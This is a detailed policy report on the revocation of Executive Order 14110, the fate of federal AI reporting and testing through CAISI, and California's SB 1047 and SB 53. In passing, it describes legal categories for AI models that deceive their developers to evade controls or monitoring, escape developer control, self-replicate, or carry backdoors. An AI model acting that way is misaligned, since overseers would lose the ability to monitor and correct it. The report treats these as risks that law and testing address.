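# The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and California's case for SB 53

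## Background: a federal order, a vetoed bill and a new law

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the Biden order"), on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects ranging from biosecurity to the labelling of AI-generated images. One provision directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. An executive order needs only a president's signature, so a later president can revoke it by signing another.

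On 29 September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires large AI developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco.

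The dates only partly fit the simple account that the federal government stopped overseeing the largest AI models and California took over. The two bills also differ so much that the governor's change of mind has more than one possible cause.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

A foundation model is an AI system trained on a broad body of data so that it can serve many purposes, from answering questions to writing software. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the term covers different systems each year. The enacted text of SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), however, uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

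An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model takes an enormous number of operations, which the computer uses to adjust the model's internal parameters. The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second without rest, they would need roughly 400 million years to do that many.

The Biden order also covered the owners of very large computing clusters, and its threshold of 10^20 operations per second gives a better sense of the industrial scale (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so they would take longer.

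The threshold counts the total number of operations used in training, not their speed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, mistakenly gives SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". No existing computer runs that fast, and the bill counts total operations.

There are two reasons to use computing power to decide who must comply. According to the same analysis, most progress in AI comes from scaling, meaning the use of ever more resources in training, so the models that take the most computation are generally the most capable. A developer can also estimate the computation before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and lists what it should consider: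 whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power does well on at least the first two criteria.

The computation threshold is still a proxy for a model's abilities. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation, so a model below the threshold may eventually match an older one above it. The experts Newsom convened after his veto agreed that a single threshold is inadequate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also reports a concern that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. SB 53 counts the computation used for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

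California's 10^26 threshold had already appeared in the Biden order, which applied it on an interim basis and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The final text of the California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined 10^26 with a second test, that the computing cost more than $100 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, written between SB 53's signing and its entry into force, counted three models above California's threshold.

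### The sequence of events

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the Biden order.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: the California Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes it. He then commissions the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to advise on regulation.
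- 7 January 2025: the date on which, according to AGORA, the proposal for SB 53 enters the record.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order through the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). It is one of 78 actions that he revokes in a single list, and the purposes he gives (diversity programmes, the border, climate policy) do not include AI.
- March 2025: the working group publishes a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.
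- 17 June 2025: the working group publishes the final version.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which becomes Chapter 138 in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).
- 1 January 2026: the law takes effect, a date that the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms.

Newsom had commissioned the working group and SB 53 had been introduced before Trump took office, so the revocation prompted neither. It could still have affected what the experts wrote and what went into the bill, which changed a great deal between introduction and signature.

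Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while the Biden order was in force and signed SB 53 after the order had been revoked. The two bills were different, so the change in federal policy does not necessarily explain why he signed the second.

### What the two bills contained

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut down the training run and every copy or derivative they controlled, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report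 safety incidents to the state Attorney General. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the thresholds. The heaviest penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They were set at up to 10 per cent of the market cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent after that.

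SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. Its most extensive duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must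 also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead. Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, although the penalty clause names only large developers.

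Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. That is a fair summary, although SB 53 also lets the state penalise large developers for breaking the standards they write for themselves or for misleading the public about their conduct. SB 1047 would have let courts judge developers against an outside standard, reasonable care. Under SB 53, a cautious company and a lax one could both comply if each described its practices honestly and covered the topics the law lists.

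The two bills differ just as much on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. SB 53 treats unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident only once it results in death or bodily injury. One category of incident under SB 53 does apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

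Some of this narrowing came after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first approved Wiener's bill. In its analysis, the committee lists the later changes and presents them as an answer to opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. At least one secondary account, the Australian explainer, still gives the $10 million figure. So the bill Newsom had before him by September 2025 was much milder than the one he had vetoed, and milder than the version the committee first approved. That might explain his signature even without a change in federal policy.

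SB 1047 and SB 53 differ slightly in how they treat outside guidance. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate "national standards", without naming an agency. SB 1047's drafters evidently expected federal guidance that the state could rely on.

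### Two arguments and two questions

Critics of SB 1047 argued that a state frontier AI law would repeat what the federal government was already doing or was about to do (the duplication objection). Supporters of SB 53 argued that a state should regulate frontier AI because the federal government does not (the vacuum argument).

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the announcement of the signing, gave the vacuum argument official backing with the words "SB 53 fills this gap." The gap could be the lack of a federal requirement that developers report to an agency, since the revocation ended the reporting duty in Biden's order. It could also be the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which Congress had not passed under either Biden or Trump. Anyone arguing from Congress's inaction could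 have made the same case in 2024, and the revocation adds little to it.

Revoking the Biden order on 20 January 2025 could have strengthened the case for a state law even if nobody in Sacramento ever cited the order, so it helps to separate two questions. The first is whether the revocation changed what Californians argued. This can be judged by comparing what the working group, the Legislature's analysts, the governor and the bill's supporters wrote and said after January 2025 with what people had said about SB 1047. The second is whether the revocation made the argument better, which depends on what the order had required, how much federal work continued without it, and whether SB 53 replaces what was lost.

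## What the revocation removed and what survived

The reporting duty took up one section, 4.2, of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. That section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to send information to the government. Developers had nothing to file until the Commerce Department acted, so how much the revocation removed depends on how far the department had got by January 2025.

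### What section 4.2 required

The section applied to any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Under the order, such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or need only easy modification to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer added safeguards against dangerous requests.

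That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Until Commerce wrote technical conditions of its own, the order therefore used the computing thresholds described earlier (10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models). Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- any current or planned training of such a model, including the physical and digital security around the training process
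- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming (a structured attempt to find a system's flaws, often by testers who act as attackers would), and what the company had done to reduce the dangers it found

The duty to report test results depended on guidance that NIST had not yet written. Until NIST issued it, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The interim wording did not require companies to run these tests. A company that did little testing would have had few results to report, but officials would have learned how little testing it had done.

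Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. The interim threshold covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose regulations under which US cloud providers would report any foreign person using their services to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of those services would have had to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities. These provisions had a different legal basis, which Biden tied to an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity in a message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. Because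 the order only required Commerce to propose the regulations, cloud providers had no new duty until the department finished them.

Section 4.2 dealt only with information. It gave officials no power to delay or forbid the release of a model, and it did not require companies to publish anything.

### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 survey

The Defense Production Act of 1950 let Biden order developers to report without a new act of Congress. The law is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence, and it lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what American industry can produce. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where it belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

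BIS explained its reasoning in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Because the statute concerns industrial supply, the bureau had to explain how AI safety tests were relevant. It argued that makers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software would need to build these models into their products. Officials therefore had to know whether American companies were developing enough suitable models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS added that the government had to prepare for hostile use of the models, for instance to develop weapons.

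Only the last of these reasons comes close to California's concern with catastrophic risk. The rest are about the military's access to dependable AI, which an administration opposed to AI regulation could also want. In its press release on the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two purposes, saying the reports would help ensure that the technology was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse.

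Section 705 of the statute also prohibits publishing the reported information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. California legislators therefore could not have used the federal reports to learn how a developer in San Francisco protected its model weights.

BIS used the power at least once. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, and collected their answers. BIS did not give the number of respondents in the proposed rule, but the survey is good evidence that the federal duty was applied in practice and that, for a time, at least some developers had to tell the government what they were building.

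### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey took place only once, but the order called for information on an ongoing basis. BIS proposed a permanent system on 11 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, and took public comments until 11 October.

Under the proposal, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a computing cluster above the threshold, or if it planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company whose activity had stopped would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop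 notifying BIS.

BIS's questions would have covered the subjects in the Biden order and anything else relevant to the models' safety and reliability or to national security. The bureau raised the networking speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines had to be in one data centre. It planned a separate survey for biological models. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations. Counting it as one would have halved the total and might have led a developer to conclude that a model fell below the threshold.

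BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. That would have been about 330 hours per company if all 15 had reported. The bureau acknowledged that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The early reports would therefore have mainly covered plans.

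The proposal was valuable mainly for the advance notice it would have given, though these figures make it look minor. Officials would have heard of a very large training run up to six months before it began, when the developer could still change its security arrangements. The duty also lapsed shortly before it would have begun to cover a growing number of models, including the three that the United States Studies Centre counted.

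Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as not finalised, based on a copy collected in November 2024. The proposal stayed on the bureau's agenda after the order was revoked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the bureau's list of planned rules for spring 2025, which still includes the reporting requirements under "Final Rule Stage".

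That entry is weak evidence that the Trump administration meant to complete the rule. Agencies can carry old entries from one agenda to the next, and the same list includes a plan to rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, a framework for controlling exports of AI technology. The entry does mean that Commerce had neither completed nor formally withdrawn the reporting rule when the agenda appeared, a few weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Commerce is unlikely to complete it later, because federal policy in 2026 relies on voluntary access to models. Formally withdrawing the proposal would change little in practice, since it never bound anyone.

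### What the January 2025 orders did

On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration revoked the Biden order in a single line of a list of revoked orders. The order's instructions lapsed immediately. Commerce no longer had a presidential mandate to demand reports from developers and cluster owners, or to propose rules on foreign cloud customers. NIST lost the assignments the order had given it, and agencies that regulate critical infrastructure no longer had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year.

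The revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done under those instructions. The revoking order required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

Three days later Trump signed a second order devoted to AI, *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its statement of purpose refers to revoking existing AI policies, but its operative sections revoke none. They required Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review all actions that agencies had taken under the Biden order and identify any that might stand in the way of American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, within the limits of the law. Where this took time,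 they had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed. The order set no deadline for the review, but it gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

BIS had only proposed its reporting rule by 20 January, so the new administration had nothing to repeal, and no regulation required the companies that had answered the 2024 survey to send anything further. If BIS had finalized the rule before that date, the rule would probably have stayed in force until the bureau repealed it, although officials would have been under pressure to grant exemptions.

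The administration also kept the legal authority to require the information again. An executive order cannot repeal the Defense Production Act, which is a statute, and the 2012 order that delegated the act's powers to Commerce is not on the January list of revoked orders. Commerce could have issued another mandatory survey the following week if the White House had wanted one. The federal government stopped collecting the information by choice, and California had no assurance that it would start again.

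### How the AI Safety Institute outlived the order

The AI Safety Institute and the reporting duty are easy to confuse because both date from the same weeks of 2023 and belonged to the Commerce Department. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the institute as established in November 2023 under the Biden order. It was originally meant to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium.

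Section 4.1 of the order assigned AI safety work to NIST without naming an institute. NIST had 270 days to produce guidance on developing generative AI safely, begin work on benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, and establish procedures for red-teaming. That deadline passed in July 2024, six months before the revocation. The AI Safety Institute existed under the Commerce Department's general authority, so the department could keep, rename or close it regardless of what happened to the order.

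The institute's access to models did not come from section 4.2 either. In August 2024, the week the California Legislature passed SB 1047, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring the models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. Newsom cited the institute's work when he vetoed SB 1047 a month later.

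The agreements let the institute's staff test models themselves, whereas under the reporting duty in section 4.2, officials would have read a company's account of its own tests. But the agreements covered only models close to release from two companies that had chosen to sign. Section 4.2 covered any company above the threshold, starting when it planned a training run. Testing a model also reveals little about where a company keeps the weights or how well it guards them.

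The institute had no power to block a release under either administration, so the revocation changed little in its legal relationship with developers. The Commerce Secretary and the White House made the important changes later.

### The new name and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement reported by Investing News Network, he said that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's agreements with developers were voluntary and its guidance was not binding, although his remark suggests that it had been restricting developers.

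CAISI's tasks changed less than its name. It was to help industry write voluntary security standards, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons remained priorities, as in the Biden order.

Two new tasks changed the institute's direction. CAISI was to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour, and to help protect American companies from what the administration considered excessive regulation by foreign governments. Investing News Network's account does not mention models evading human control, which was one of the Biden order's concerns. It describes covert malicious behaviour as a danger in adversaries' systems.

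After the renaming, staff who had tested American models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons could continue to do so, with national security replacing safety as the stated reason. Investing News Network describes the renaming as a sharp ideological break, which fits Lutnick's statement but is less convincing as a description of the work.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the order of 23 January had commissioned, confirmed this reading. The law firm Paul Hastings counts more than 90 federal policy actions in the plan, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies expert in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. CAISI also had to look for vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI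 systems, study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and help other federal agencies evaluate the AI they use.

The plan that summer included a federal programme for testing frontier models but did not require developers to take part. That was the federal position when the Legislature passed SB 53 and Newsom signed it. What happened to CAISI afterwards could not have influenced either decision, but it is relevant to whether the vacuum argument has held up.

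### CAISI's work in 2026

CAISI's programme grew in the first months of 2026. In March it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, assess AI tools. Smith (2026) explains in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that CAISI would supply methods for measuring the tools' security and reliability before and after agencies adopt them. This work serves the government as a customer and may improve what agencies buy, but it does little to oversee the models that developers sell to everybody else.

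On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest account of how the testing works. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies can participate, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

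CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This self-reported figure does not separate American from foreign models, or tests done before the renaming from those done after. Still, it suggests that the federal government had not stopped examining frontier AI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also reports a new initiative on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and a partnership with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI while keeping data confidential.

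The stated purpose of the agreements was to support "voluntary product improvements". A company could release a model despite a worrying result, or decline to sign an agreement at all. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* names five developers that work with CAISI (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI), and Meta is not among them. Section 4.2 would have applied to Meta or any other American company whose training exceeded the threshold, whether or not it wanted to cooperate.

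CAISI did all this with little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years. Its funding therefore stayed the same after Trump took office, even as models became more capable. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. He told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the hearing that it could use more, partly because private companies pay testing experts far better than the government does.

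CAISI's leadership was less stable than its budget. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, then also became acting director.

### The White House takes closer control

The larger change of 2026 began on 2 June, when Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on promoting AI innovation and security. The order encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, according to Defense One (2026). An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, but the administration abandoned it after industry complaints. The order also forbids federal agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products.

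The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer for members of Congress, finds some tasks in the Trump administration's order similar to those in the Biden order, but describes the oversight of advanced models as voluntary. By mid-2026, then, the administration had returned to the view that the government should examine powerful models before the public gets them, but not to the view that developers should have to cooperate.

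The new order also weakened CAISI's public role. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. These people also said the White House had ordered CAISI to take down its May announcement. Some officials complained that the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. CAISI continued to test models internally, so the instruction mainly limited what outsiders could learn.

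The halt lasted longer than its stated reason would suggest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published on 8 November, found that publication had still not resumed and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. By then the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. It had lost staff, still lacked a permanent director, and had about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

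Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The two reports rely on different unnamed sources and differ on the arrangement, but both describe CAISSI officials reporting to the White House. Critics fear that political officials could soften findings that displease the industry, while others expect a unit closer to the president to gain influence and perhaps money. Neither group suggests that the testing has ended.

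Trump has continued to favour voluntary commitments. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 providing for internal and external reviews of their work. The Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. Congress still had not passed a broad law on AI development or use.

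Washington still has compulsory powers over AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express. But restrictions imposed on one company during a dispute do not give the government regular information about all AI companies, which section 4.2 was meant to provide.

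### Compulsory and voluntary functions

"Vacuum" accurately describes only the functions that would have bound companies, all of which ended or never began. Federal standards work and model testing continued, first under a new name and then under closer White House control. The public reports are a partial exception, because CAISI was free to issue them when Newsom signed SB 53 but stopped in 2026.

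| Federal function | Compulsory for companies? | Outcome | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's mandate to collect reports on frontier models and large computing clusters | Yes | Ended | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, after at least one mandatory survey |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Yes | Never completed | BIS proposed it in September 2024 and still listed it as pending in its spring 2025 agenda |
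| Mandate to propose rules on foreign customers of US cloud services | Yes, once Commerce had completed the rules | Ended | The mandate lapsed with the Biden order |
| Testing of models before release | No | Continued voluntarily | CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has since carried on internally |
| Standards and evaluation guidance | No | Redirected | The emphasis moved to national security, foreign AI systems and the government's own use of AI |
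| Public reports on model tests | No | Ended in 2026 | The White House told CAISI to stop in June 2026, and publication had not resumed |

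## The objection that SB 1047 duplicated federal work

The Biden order was in force throughout the fight over SB 1047. By August 2024, when the Legislature held its final votes, the AI Safety Institute was operating and developers of the largest models had answered one compulsory federal survey. Many opponents of the bill cited this federal activity, but they used it to support four different claims, and only one was that California would duplicate federal work. Trump's revocation of the order five months after the votes weakened some of these claims more than others.

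### Four claims about the federal role

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) made the duplication claim most plainly. In this letter of 22 August, the national business lobby told Newsom that the bill's requirements were premature and "would duplicate the federal efforts", but did not name those efforts. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a business coalition addressed to legislators that month, gave an example. In July the Commerce Department had released draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute on assessing and reducing the risks of powerful models, as the Biden order required. The coalition cited this as proof that "the federal government IS acting". *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, made a milder version of the claim. The two associations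 wrote that leading developers were already working with the institute and that federal coordination should remain the "backbone" of policy.

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued almost the reverse, that California was legislating before federal scientists had finished their work. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill tied developers to NIST guidance that "does not yet exist". She argued that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were too undeveloped for any developer to confirm with confidence that a model might cause a critical harm. Two days later, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) repeated her argument that California was acting too early. By 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, had asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government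 Technology quotes them as calling this step "somewhat unusual".

OpenAI's main claim was that national security is the federal government's responsibility. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener of 21 August (*Senate Bill 1047*, 2024) that federal agencies should manage the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He wrote that these agencies had the expertise, and that states would weaken the whole effort by competing with them for scarce specialists. OpenAI accepted that states could regulate narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

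Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both members of Congress, took a similar position in a letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws from being overridden by federal law, but they thought states should defer to Congress on frontier AI. They added that the federal government would have to negotiate any international rules.

The fourth claim was that state laws would conflict with one another. OpenAI preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws". The U.S. Chamber feared that a patchwork would discourage small businesses from using open-source models, which their developers release for anyone to use and modify. In August 2024 this was still a prediction. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, promoted the bill as the first of its kind in the country, and the first such law would have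 no others to conflict with. But the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, if its model was large enough, and other states could have written their laws the same way.

Some opponents made arguments that did not depend on the federal government. Eight groups signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), in which they objected that the bill regulated model development instead of misuse and that the harms it addressed were theoretical. Representative Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley supported legislation in principle but thought this bill would be ineffective, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

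Of the four claims about the federal role, only the claim that SB 1047 duplicated federal work depended on a federal programme already existing. Lofgren's objection depended on a federal programme producing usable standards later. The claims about national security and conflicting state laws are about which level of government should regulate, so a person could hold them even if the federal government did nothing.

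### What the duplication claim assumed

The U.S. Chamber gave the duplication claim less than a sentence. For it to be a good reason to veto the bill, four things had to be true:

- The federal government already imposed duties on the developers of the largest models, or soon would.
- Those duties covered the same conduct as SB 1047.
- A second set of duties would add costs without making the public safer.
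- The federal duties would last.

The best evidence for the opponents' case was the mandatory survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent to developers in January 2024. Neither OpenAI nor the trade associations mentioned the survey or the reporting requirement behind it in their letters. They cited only voluntary measures: draft guidance, the institute's cooperation with developers, and safety commitments that companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

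OpenAI wrote that it had "signed on to" the Biden order, which it described as including voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and the reporting duty was compulsory. OpenAI probably confused the order with the July 2023 commitments, which its letter also mentions. The bureau's proposal for quarterly reports would have helped the opponents more, but it came out on 11 September, after the Legislature had voted.

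### SB 1047 and the Biden order compared

The table sets the main duties in SB 1047 against section 4.2 of the Biden order.

| SB 1047 | Section 4.2 of the Biden order | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft and misuse before training | Tell Commerce what protections are in place | Same subject, but the order set no minimum |
| Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | Nothing comparable | None |
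| Write and follow a safety protocol that includes a testing procedure | Tell Commerce the results of red-team tests | Partial, because the order's interim wording did not require any tests |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Nothing comparable | None |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | Nothing comparable | None |
| Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Keep Commerce informed about training, security and test results | Slight, because the order had no separate duty for incidents |
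| Identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Report large clusters to Commerce, which also had to propose rules on foreign cloud customers | Partial, because the bill also covered domestic customers |
| Do not prevent employees from reporting dangers | Nothing comparable | None |

Most of the duties that made SB 1047 controversial had no federal counterpart. The California Chamber criticized the shutdown requirement and the risk of liability, and the U.S. Chamber thought some developers might find the requirements impossible to meet. These complaints are hard to reconcile with the claim of duplication, because the bill could hardly have imposed such heavy new burdens if federal rules had already required the same conduct.

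The real overlap was in what developers would have had to report. A developer would have described its security measures and test results to Commerce and then repeated much of that information for California. This would have been tedious but, judging by the bureau's estimate of the hours its quarterly reporting system would take, a small burden for companies that could afford to train such models. Amendments in August had also added public reporting to the bill, which Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed as an improvement, whereas the Defense Production Act generally kept the federal reports confidential.

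SB 1047 and Executive Order 14110 probably looked more alike than they were because Wiener had borrowed the order's definitions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that the bill used the order's reporting threshold. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also matched the order's. The shared definitions reduced the burden on developers by letting them count their operations once for both governments.

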